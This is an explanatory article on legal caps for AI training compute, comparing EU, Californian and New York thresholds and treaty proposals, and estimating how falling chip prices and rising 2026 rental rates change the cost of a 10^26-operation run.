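# Fixed caps on AI training compute when computing keeps getting cheaper

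## What a compute cap is and why the price of computing matters to it

A compute cap is a legal limit on the number of calculations that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers train models such as those behind ChatGPT by running enormous numbers of simple calculations on specialised chips, and models trained with more calculations have generally been more capable. Most supporters propose a cap as part of an international treaty to keep AI systems from becoming more powerful than people can safely control.

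A compute cap limits the number of operations used in training, and the cost of reaching that limit falls as chips improve. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites a similar rate for machine-learning chips, with operations per dollar doubling every 2.1 years. A training run that uses every permitted operation and costs 100 units of money today will then cost 50 in two years, 25 in four and about 3 in ten. If the cap stays the same over that decade, a limit that only a handful of rich companies could reach at the start will come within the budget of many more organisations, including some that the regulator may never have heard of.

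### Operations, speed and the training run

The unit in these rules is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The totals are so large that writers give them in powers of ten. Raising the exponent by one, from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, means ten times as much computing.

FLOP, the total number of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip or group of chips performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Its successor, the H100, reaches about 989 trillion per second at its peak. At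 these speeds, 10^26 operations would take a single A100 roughly 10,000 years, a single H100 about 3,200 years, and 10,000 H100s together about 117 days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and achieve only a share of their peak speed, known as utilisation.

The total is 10^26 in all three cases. A limit in FLOP therefore applies equally to an old, slow cluster and a new, fast one, and legislators don't have to rewrite it for each generation of chips. For the same reason, the limit doesn't measure how easily a developer can reach it.

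A training run sets a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The computer feeds the model data, compares its predictions with the actual data, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats. The first and traditionally largest stage, pre-training, uses a broad range of text or other material. Developers then refine the model by fine-tuning it on narrower data and by reinforcement learning, in which the model gets feedback on its attempts at a task.

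People disagree about whether these later stages should count towards the total. Heim and Koessler would leave them out. They argue that the evidence linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, and fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the operations when they wrote in 2024. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York count the later stages. The training total excludes inference, the operations that a finished model uses to answer its users, although *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that for a widely used model these can exceed the training total by several orders of magnitude.

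### Why regulators count operations

A ban on dangerous AI needs to be based on something that people can measure before a model is trained, though legislators would presumably rather limit the danger directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, gives the main reason in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then it may be too late to contain it.

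A developer can calculate the total number of operations in advance from the model's design and the amount of training data, and has good reason to, since a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips. European guidelines already rely on developers being able to do this. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks once its model meets the EU's threshold or once the company expects it to. The reasoning is that nobody allocates that much computing without a plan.

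Outsiders can also check how much computing was used. Heim and Koessler note that a cloud company that rents out chips can tell how much computing a customer has used without seeing the customer's training data or the model's design. That would be important under a treaty, because rival states would be unlikely to open their best systems to one another's inspectors.

The link between operations and capability is looser. It rests on scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have observed between training compute and a model's loss, which measures its prediction errors. More compute goes with lower loss, lower loss tends to go with greater abilities, and greater abilities can bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler consider each of these relationships imperfect and call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

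*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes two cases that show how crude a measure training compute is of what a model can do. The smaller versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could do almost no arithmetic, but performance jumped well above chance when training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. In the other case, users of MegaSyn, a specialised drug-design tool, reversed its goal and had it search for poisons. It listed tens of thousands of candidate molecules in less than six hours, including some already known as toxic agents. Such specialised scientific models can need very little training compute, so a limit aimed at the largest general-purpose models would not cover them.

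Finally, the cost of a training run rises with the number of operations it uses, so at any given moment a run ten times as large costs about ten times as much. In 2024 Heim and Koessler counted this in favour of compute thresholds, because a high enough threshold would spare start-ups and universities. They also recognised that this advantage would shrink as falling prices let smaller organisations cross the same threshold. A developer in 2036 will still be able to estimate a run's operations before starting it, but it is much less certain that the threshold will still single out rich developers.

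### Caps and trigger thresholds

A compute cap makes it illegal to train an AI model with more than a set amount of compute, while a trigger threshold allows such training but attaches duties to it, such as reporting or testing. The compute thresholds in the main AI laws of 2026 are all triggers, though public discussion tends to treat caps and triggers as the same thing.

The lowest of these thresholds is in the European Union's AI Act. The text consolidated to 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The model then counts as one with systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since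 2 August 2026. None of them limits how large a model a company may train.

California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, signed by Governor Newsom in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The National Law Review explains that the heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenues above $500 million, who must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. This revenue test gives the law some protection against falling prices, because a small firm that can one day afford a run of 10^26 operations would take on only the lighter duties. A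 cap could hardly make the same allowance, because exempting small firms would defeat its purpose.

New York has adopted the same definition. According to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026 and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, which is closer to a prohibition than anything in the European or Californian texts. But the statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. A company that has filed it and paid its share of the regulator's costs may train at any scale.

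New York's first definition shows the problem with using a dollar threshold. The earlier bill, also on the New York State Senate's site, covered models that both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. A developer who did such a run for $90 million would have fallen outside that test, and as chips improved, larger runs would have too. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the amendment dropped the dollar figure and followed California. A threshold based only on operations avoids this problem, but as computing gets cheaper, it covers developers with less money.

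Real caps are found only in proposals. MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed treaty proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found similar layers in several of them, with oversight above one threshold and, in some, a prohibition above a higher one.

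Heim and Koessler would object to resting a prohibition on compute, because they think a crude measure should trigger only light and reversible duties. They would use compute as an initial filter and let tests of the finished model determine what its developer has to do. If a harmless model crosses such a threshold, someone has to do a round of tests and paperwork, whereas a cap would prevent anyone from building the model. MIRI agrees that compute is a rough measure but still favors a cap, set well below the compute used to train the largest existing models, because nobody knows how many operations a dangerous system would take. The two sides mostly agree on how well compute tracks risk, but they disagree about whether there is still time to act once a developer has trained a dangerous model and discovered what it can do.

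No jurisdiction appears to have a cap in force as of December 2026. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a federal trigger at 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office. A binding federal limit looks unlikely in the near term. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* describes Trump as strongly opposed to any binding AI regulation and notes that overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. Some of the pressure for limits now comes from the industry. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to the pre-training of its next model, while the heads of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence. Neither is a compute cap, because Anthropic's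 delay is voluntary and OpenAI's proposal would limit capability.

### Cheaper hardware and better algorithms

The cap considered here is a hypothetical law that forbids anyone from performing a training run of more than 10^26 operations and makes no provision for changing that number. California and New York already use the same figure in their laws, so the hypothetical law differs only in how it treats runs above it. A capped run is one that uses exactly the permitted maximum.

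Two kinds of progress affect this law in different ways. Chips deliver more operations per dollar, and researchers find methods that get more out of each operation. European legislators considered both in Article 51, which lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" among the developments that may call for a new threshold.

Cheaper chips and better algorithms have different effects under a compute cap. If algorithms and training data stopped improving but chips did not, a capped run in ten years would produce much the same model as one today, but it would cost far less and many more organisations could perform it. If chips stopped improving but algorithms did not, the same few companies could afford the run, but each year's capped model would be more capable than the last. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor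 of about three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would achieve after one year what had previously taken 3 × 10^26, which is more than the cap allows.

Cheaper hardware lets more organisations perform a training run at the cap, while better algorithms make the resulting model more capable. Better algorithms also widen access, because they let a developer match an older capped model with a smaller run. An organisation that cannot afford the full 10^26 operations may therefore still match the best model that was legal to train last year.

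Past growth in training compute also reflects a third factor, the willingness to spend. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that only two models had passed 10^23 operations in 2017, against more than 200 when the article was written. Heim and Koessler attribute the rapid growth in training compute largely to rising investment, so cheaper chips explain only part of that increase. Under a cap, the richest developers could no longer use more money or cheaper chips to make their largest runs larger, though they could still perform more runs of the permitted size. Cheaper chips would continue to bring developers below the cap closer to it.

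Falling computing prices cause a different problem for a cap than for a trigger. When more firms cross a trigger threshold, the burden of compliance and supervision grows, and Heim and Koessler accept this as one reason to raise the threshold. Under a cap, firms that can newly afford 10^26 operations could also exceed that limit, and raising the cap would legalise the larger training runs that the law was meant to prevent.

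## Choosing the unit and the number

Proposals to ban large training runs set the threshold anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold range. Most of the variation comes from what each author wants the cap to achieve and which other rules would accompany it. The unit also matters, because a dollar limit and an operations limit that allow the same training run when a law passes can allow very different runs five years later, as computing gets cheaper.

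### The proposed caps

An early proposal for a fixed cap, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), set a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24 operations, above which states would prohibit anyone, civilian or military, from developing, possessing or using an AI system. At 10^21 operations or more, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. The draft called both numbers imperfect proxies and required the parties to review the ban at least once a year. Because the ban covered use as well as training, it would have applied to products already on sale, such as GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it was the first model to pass 10^25 operations, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its own later agreement.

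*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight newer proposals and found that four specified thresholds. The first, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is the MIRI draft, which aims to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The second, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), presents a design for a "pause button" for the largest training runs. The third is *A Narrow Path* (2025), in which Miotti returned to the subject with co-authors. The fourth, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, combines a high cap with strict legal liability.

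| Proposal | Ban on training above | Lighter duties from | Limit on speed | Purpose and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty draft | 10^24 | 10^21 (regulation) | None | Hold AI below human level until an international agency can show it is safe to build; the number should fall as algorithms improve |
| Scher and colleagues, for MIRI | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 (approval and monitoring) | Only on unmonitored chip clusters | Prevent superintelligence, with a margin below the best models of 2025 because nobody knows where the danger begins |
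| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None | Stop large runs before uncontrollable abilities emerge, using an objective measure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 (licence) | 10^19 FLOP/s; licence from 10^17 | Outer limit for a system that puts frontier development under one international body |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 (registration and reporting) | 10^20 FLOP/s; reporting from 10^18 | Backstop against runaway superintelligence, set above every model that existed in March 2025 |

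The 10^25 entry is the least firm. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict limit, citing a paper that Koopmanschap wrote with Al Ramiah and others. But that paper mentions 10^25 only as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, and crossing it would "trigger higher scrutiny". Al Ramiah and colleagues argue for using compute as the measure, rather than for this number, because tests for dangerous capabilities can miss failures nobody has thought of.

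The two proposals at 10^27 rely less on the number. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. He would regulate those systems through licensing and by holding developers liable even when they were not at fault, and use the cap only to stop a runaway to superintelligence. He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, which he describes as more centralised than his own plan and more reliant on categorical prohibitions.

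The low caps rely less on other rules to limit risk. A hypothetical ban at 10^26 operations would be a tenth of Aguirre's backstop and a hundred times MIRI's margin, so its drafters could not use the reasoning behind either number. They would have to argue that runs of up to 10^26 are safe enough to allow, or name the other rules that would cover them.

### Why MIRI went below the frontier

MIRI's number is lower than the training compute of some models already in public use when it published the draft. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 4 × 10^24 operations, and gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released openly, used about 5 × 10^24. MIRI doesn't think any 2025 model was dangerous in the sense that concerns it. One argument for a cap at or slightly above the frontier is that it would allow every model that had so far proved harmless.

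MIRI objects that nobody can say how far above the frontier the danger lies. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which can't be used to judge safety until someone links it to real abilities. They also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, but both were improving quickly. Developers therefore cannot use a scaling curve to find the number of operations at which an AI system could take over AI research.

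The delay before the agreement takes effect is a further reason. MIRI imagined this would be one to two years after it wrote. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a run of 10^24 operations would by then achieve what had taken between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 in 2025. The training runs for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B fall within that range. Most of the apparent margin below those models would therefore be gone when the agreement took effect, and MIRI adds that more recent data suggest an even faster trend.

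Scher and colleagues cite precedents from arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set warship limits that forced the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large ships, so states have accepted ceilings below what they already had. The comparison is weaker for existing models, because MIRI would let people keep using those trained before the agreement, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Developers had openly released the parameters of many of these models, and no treaty could recall those copies. The separate limit of 10^23 operations on post-training (any training after the first stage) is meant to stop people from substantially upgrading these older models.

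MIRI admits it is betting that 10^24 operations are too few to build superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. It is also betting that runs below 10^22, which nobody would monitor, will remain too small even if secret research breaches the agreement. To improve the odds, MIRI would restrict research into better training methods, and inspectors would allow monitored runs to use only techniques on an approved list. MIRI also accepts that a cap set too low would give up a great deal of useful AI, so the draft lets its technical body authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

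A law that capped training at 10^26 operations without restricting research would rest on the same sort of bet while allowing a hundred times as much compute, and the bet would have to hold each year as algorithms improved. MIRI acknowledges that the higher cap has a practical advantage, since a run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one on 1,000, but it gave this little weight in choosing its threshold.

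### What a limit on speed adds

A cap on total operations doesn't limit how quickly a developer performs them or how the finished model is used. A company could train a model with exactly 10^26 operations and then run it on every chip it can buy. Aguirre proposes a second cap, on running models, because a system that works hundreds of times faster than people could be dangerous for that reason alone. This cap forbids a rate above 10^20 operations per second, calculated by dividing the computing used to produce the next output by the time between outputs. That rate is equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips working as one system at their peak 16-bit speed.

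A speed limit sets a minimum duration for a training run of a given size. At 10^20 operations per second, a run of 10^27 operations takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. At the 10^19 per second that *A Narrow Path* would allow, the same run takes more than three years. If that limit covers a training cluster, a developer training for a single year could reach only about 3 × 10^26 operations, so the speed limit would restrict the developer much more than a total cap of 10^27 would. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 116 days at the lower speed and just under 12 days at the higher one.

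Those extra months would give a regulator time to notice a run and stop it before it passes the cap. If only the total were capped, a large enough cluster could exceed it in days. Speed is also easier to check, because an inspector can count the chips in a building in a single visit and calculate their maximum speed, whereas checking a total requires records of what the chips did throughout training. Scher and colleagues rely on the same relationship between speed and time when they restrict clusters outside monitored sites, so that an illegally large run there would be impractically slow.

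A speed limit cannot replace a cap on total operations, because a patient developer can accumulate any number of operations without exceeding it. A fixed speed limit also becomes outdated as chips get faster. Aguirre expects it to catch smaller and smaller clusters, and perhaps eventually single processors.

Other hardware measurements could help in an investigation. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss how quickly chips can move data in and out of memory and share it with one another, since slowness in either can keep a cluster well below its rated speed. They consider these measures too complex and variable to serve as the main threshold.

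### Operations or dollars

Legislators could instead cap what a developer may spend on a training run. Money is easier for the public to understand than powers of ten, and a dollar figure directly separates rich developers from everyone else. Two American bills tried this, each along with an operations threshold.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million, adjusted for inflation. The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act combined the same two numbers. In both bills, crossing the thresholds triggered requirements. Under SB 1047, a developer that exceeded both could still train a model of any size if it first adopted a safety plan and could shut the model down.

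The two tests started out close together. MIRI estimates that 10^24 operations would cost around a million dollars, and at that price 10^26 would cost about $100 million. Cheaper chips then pull them apart. Suppose price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys after inflation, rises by 49 per cent a year. After five years a fixed real budget pays for 1.49^5, or about 7.3, times as many operations:

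- A cap of $100 million would permit runs of about 7.3 × 10^26 operations.
- A cap of 10^26 operations would still permit 10^26, at a cost of about $14 million.

Even at the slower rate that Heim and Koessler cite, a doubling every 2.1 years, the compute permitted under the dollar cap would grow slightly more than fivefold in five years. Leaving out the inflation adjustment would slow the growth only a little. With inflation at 3 per cent a year, a nominal $100 million would lose about 14 per cent of its value in five years, and at the faster rate the permitted run would still grow more than sixfold.

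This growth can be useful in a trigger because it spares small firms paperwork, but it is much harder to defend in a prohibition, which is meant to limit how powerful models become. The strongest legal model would improve with this growth and also with better algorithms.

Whether a law covers runs that exceed both limits or either one matters as much as the numbers. A ban that copied SB 1047 and applied only to runs above both limits would share the weakness of New York's first definition, and falling prices would soon make the operations figure irrelevant. If the ban instead applied to runs above either limit, the dollar figure would become irrelevant as soon as 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million.

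Developers would also find a dollar cap harder to plan around and easier to manipulate. A company that rents chips receives a bill, but one that owns its chips has to decide how much of their purchase price, electricity and maintenance belongs to a particular run. A government could also lower the apparent cost of its national champion's computing by subsidising it. SB 1047 dealt with this by using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, as the developer reasonably assessed it. But to apply that price, the regulator still has to measure how much computing the run used, and then argue about prices as well. Developers could also get under the cap by waiting. If the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by 49 per cent a year, a $120 million plan would fall below a $100 million limit in less than six months.

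If a treaty set the cap in money, the parties would have to agree on whose prices to use. A cap on operations avoids exchange rates and subsidies, and inspectors can check the count from the chips. Operations are the better unit for limiting the size of training runs, though parties could still manipulate which operations count.

### Counting rules

A drafter first has to decide what kind of arithmetic to count. Computers can store a number in 32 bits, 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer. Shorter formats are less precise but faster, and an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If a law converted all operations into 16-bit equivalents by bit length, an 8-bit operation would count as half a 16-bit one, so a developer could do twice as many operations under the same cap by training in 8 bits. If the price-performance of chips improves by 49 per cent a year, it takes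 about 21 months to produce a gain of the same size.

Miotti's 2023 draft defined a floating-point operation as a 32-bit one. Read literally, that leaves out the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that developers mostly use to train large models. Scher and colleagues include these formats by counting either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 10^24 8-bit operations counts as 10^24, while 10^24 32-bit operations would count as about 2 × 10^24 if the conversion follows the number of bits. SB 1047 counted integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer could not lower its count by switching to integer arithmetic. A law could also weight each format by how well models train in it, but someone would have to update the weights as training methods changed.

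Limits on computing speed also need to specify the number format of the operations they count. Aguirre equates 10^18 operations per second with about 1,000 Nvidia H100s or about 100 of the newer B200s. The B200 is only a little over twice as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the tenfold difference appears only if one counts the B200's operations in a much shorter format.

A law that counts only pre-training lets a developer stay under the cap by moving its effort into fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues count both, along with any other process that optimises a model's parameters. Their post-training limit applies to each run, however, so a developer might try to divide a large upgrade into several smaller ones. Inspectors must approve runs above 10^22 operations and could refuse them. SB 1047 took a middle course and covered a fine-tuned version of a covered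 model if the fine-tuning itself used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Aguirre would count the computing used to train the original model, fine-tune it, and prepare the data towards a fine-tuned model's total. This prevents developers from evading the cap by splitting a run, but it also means that nobody could legally fine-tune a model trained right up to the cap, even if the fine-tuning could be done on a laptop. Developers would have to stop somewhat short of the cap to leave room for their customers to fine-tune.

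A smaller question is whether discarded training runs count toward the total. Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. Aguirre doesn't count the discarded versions if a person chose among them. A developer could therefore train twenty models with 5 × 10^25 operations each, have someone pick one, and report only 5 × 10^25, although the whole project used 10^27. Scher and colleagues count large automated searches over training settings if the search updates a model's parameters.

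The largest differences arise when one model helps to train another. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". More generally, a developer can have an existing model write synthetic data, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, and train a new model on it. Suppose the teacher took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, generating the data took 10^25, and training the student took 3 × 10^25. Under a cap of 10^26, the student is well within the limit if only its own training counts, but illegal if everything counts, because the total is 1.2 × 10^26.

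Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed a model's output, tracing back until he reaches material that a person has significantly changed. The principle is sound, because the student model benefits from all of that earlier work. But an inspector would need to know where the training data came from, and much of the text on the internet now comes from AI systems. Somebody would also have to decide how much editing counts as significant.

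Scher and colleagues define a training run by the updating of parameters, which seems to leave out the computing that produced the data. To compensate, they require a developer planning a run above 10^22 operations to submit its training data and code for review and to use only approved techniques. The 2025 New York bill explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

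If models larger than a cap of 10^26 operations already exist, the law needs a rule from its first day on whether a student model's total includes the operations used to train its teacher. Suppose a company trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations before the law took effect. If the teacher's training counts, every student of that model exceeds the cap, however small the student is. If only the student's own training counts, the company can keep using a teacher trained with five times as many operations as the cap allows.

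## Costing a capped run year by year

Once a law has settled which operations count, the cost of a capped run depends on the chips' speed and hourly price. In mid-October 2026, renting enough Nvidia H100s to perform 10^26 operations would have cost about $190 million. Buyers have been getting much more computing for their money since 2023, but rental prices rose for most of 2026, so the cost of the run does not fall steadily from year to year.

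### The cost in October 2026

The calculation has two steps:

- Chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)
- Cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Suppose the training run achieves 40 per cent of the H100's peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Each chip then performs about 396 trillion operations per second, or 1.42 × 10^18 per hour (3,600 seconds), so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. A developer could finish the run in a year with about 8,000 chips, or in a month with just under 100,000.

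For the hourly price, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the level of an index of completed H100 rentals on 16 October. The index covers neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, and gives more weight to rentals with higher volumes. At $2.74 an hour, 70.2 million chip-hours cost $192 million. The same calculation for other sizes of run gives:

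| Size of run | H100-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.7 million | $1.9 million |
| 10^25 | 7 million | $19 million |
| 10^26 | 70 million | $190 million |
| 10^27 | 702 million | $1.9 billion |

MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars for 10^24 operations is roughly half the figure here. Different assumptions about utilisation and rent can easily produce that gap. The 10^26 run would cost $154 million at 50 per cent utilisation and $257 million at 30 per cent. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve the cost, even under a counting rule that, like MIRI's, would not allow a larger run.

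The price depends on who is renting and on what terms. EconoTimes also reports a provisional median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour for the same week, which would bring the cost to $248 million. Some customers can pay much less by committing for longer. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that a provider in eastern China quoted 14.58 yuan per chip-hour for a five-year lease, or about $2.18 at late-November exchange rates. The run would cost about $153 million at that price, but the deal was not yet complete, and the customer would have to keep paying for years after the run ended.

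Before December 2026, a regulator looking for an official reference price would have had few options. That month S&P Global Energy, whose Platts division publishes benchmark prices for commodities such as natural gas, announced daily assessments of U.S. rental prices for the H100 and three newer Nvidia chips. The assessments cover on-demand rentals, which customers take without a long contract, and cheaper "interruptible" rentals, which the provider can cut short. They should make the calculation easier to repeat each year, but they do not cover the negotiated contracts that a developer would probably need for a run this large.

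The $190 million pays only for the chip-hours of one successful run. It leaves out salaries for researchers and engineers, the cost of obtaining and preparing data, small experiments to choose the model's design, and large runs that fail and have to be restarted. If a developer used as much computing on experiments and failed runs as on the final run, its computing bill would double to about $380 million. Experiments get cheaper as computing does, but there is no reason to expect salaries to fall when chips improve.

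### How quickly chips have become better value

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. At 49 per cent a year, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

The estimate is based on the chips that companies actually bought. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total peak performance of all chips sold by the total spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Each chip's weight in the average is therefore its share of that quarter's spending, so an excellent chip that hardly anyone buys makes almost no difference. The data cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. To compare chips that use different number formats, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many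 operations with half as many bits scores the same.

Performance per dollar improved unevenly. It grew only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In the second quarter of 2024, the H100 and the similar H200 accounted for about 70 per cent of spending. By the last quarter of 2025 they accounted for 1 per cent, and two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, for almost 80 per cent. A GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. The H100's price fell only from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

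An official who measured the trend in early 2024 would have concluded that the cost of a capped run was hardly falling, but a year later would have found it halving annually. Even over the full three years, the estimate depends on the method. The average in the last quarter was about 2.5 times that in the first, or growth of roughly 40 per cent a year. Epoch AI gets 49 per cent by fitting a trend line through all twelve quarters.

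Longer comparisons give similar rates. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016. Over nine years, that is also about 49 per cent a year. Nvidia cannot repeat part of that gain, which came from introducing Tensor Cores in 2017. These circuits are designed specifically for the matrix arithmetic that AI models use.

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied the graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip most AI developers use, that Nvidia released for data centres from the mid-2000s through 2025. They found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years and release prices every 5.03 years. Dividing the first trend by the second suggests that speed per dollar doubled about every two years, or rose by 41 per cent a year. This rough estimate falls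 within Epoch AI's interval, as does the doubling every 2.1 years that Heim and Koessler cite.

Del Sozzo and colleagues cover a longer period than Epoch AI and compare similar chips from one company, but a chip's release price may differ from what customers later pay. Epoch AI's data reflect what customers bought, but cover only three years. Both studies avoid giving a lot of weight to rarely used devices, a problem Del Sozzo and colleagues find in earlier research. They say this problem is one reason some earlier estimates of progress in 16-bit speed were 26 to 37 percentage points lower than theirs.

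Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that the size and speed of a chip's external memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. If arithmetic speed keeps improving more than twice as fast as memory, chips may spend more of their time waiting for data. A fall in utilisation from 40 to 30 per cent would raise the chip-hours a capped run needs by a third, cancelling most of a year's 49 per cent improvement. Better software may prevent such a fall, but neither study measures the speed that real training runs achieve.

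Epoch AI's figure has other limits as a guide to what a run will cost. It covers only the purchase price of the chip or module, not the rest of the server, the building or the electricity. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, it uses what those companies pay their manufacturers. This makes Google's TPU v6e appear almost six times as cost-effective as an H100, but an outside customer could not have bought it at that price. Most chips keep a single price throughout the data, which misses later discounts. The interval of 36 to 66 per cent reflects only the scatter in twelve quarters of data, not uncertainty about whether the trend will continue. The data also stop at the end of 2025, just before the market for computing changed.

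### Why rents rose in 2026

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps arrange rentals, bases its price index on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and providers. These prices raise the cost of a capped run from about $119 million to $165 million in five months. If price-performance improved by 49 per cent a year and rents fell to match, undoing that increase would take about ten months, compared with five and a half years at 6 per cent a year.

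Rents kept rising after March. In April, the Omdia analyst Vlad Galabov argued at a conference that demand was outrunning supply, with the cost of computing time on Nvidia chips up about 48 per cent in recent months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026). Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reports that H100 rents rose 63 per cent in a single month that spring, based on data from Ornn, a start-up that tracks the price of computing.

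By October rents had risen for every Nvidia model that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz tracked with Ornn's data. Asianet Newsable reports rises since January of 160 per cent for the H200, 120 per cent for the B200 and 35 per cent for the H100. A Russian article on the same research, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 143 per cent for the H200 and 54 per cent for the H100, so the exact figures are doubtful. In both reports, even the A100, a six-year-old chip, cost more to rent than in January. According to the Russian article, H100 rents on Ornn's measure had first fallen to about 23 per cent below their January level. That fall came in the first quarter, when the one-year contract price in SemiAnalysis' index was rising, so it matters which kind of rent a regulator follows.

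Rents can rise even while chipmakers offer more performance for the money, because rents depend on how many chips are already running and how much other customers will pay to use them. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis saw demand surge from AI agents, which call a model repeatedly to complete a task, and from image and video generation. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. Galabov said shortages of power, memory and chipmaking capacity were limiting supply.

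Some of the pressure came from hardware prices. Memory makers were charging several times as much as a year earlier, and SemiAnalysis found that server makers raised their prices by more than the cost of their parts had risen. Some operators responded by delaying or abandoning new clusters, which further reduced the supply of chips for rent. Purchase price-performance may therefore have improved more slowly in 2026 too, at least for complete servers.

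Higher rents benefit a chip's owner. At $1.70 an hour, an H100 bought for $26,000 earns back its price in about 21 months of continuous rental, not counting the server, electricity and other costs. At $2.74 an hour, it takes 13 months. Because the chip is no faster, the customer pays 61 per cent more for each operation at the higher rent.

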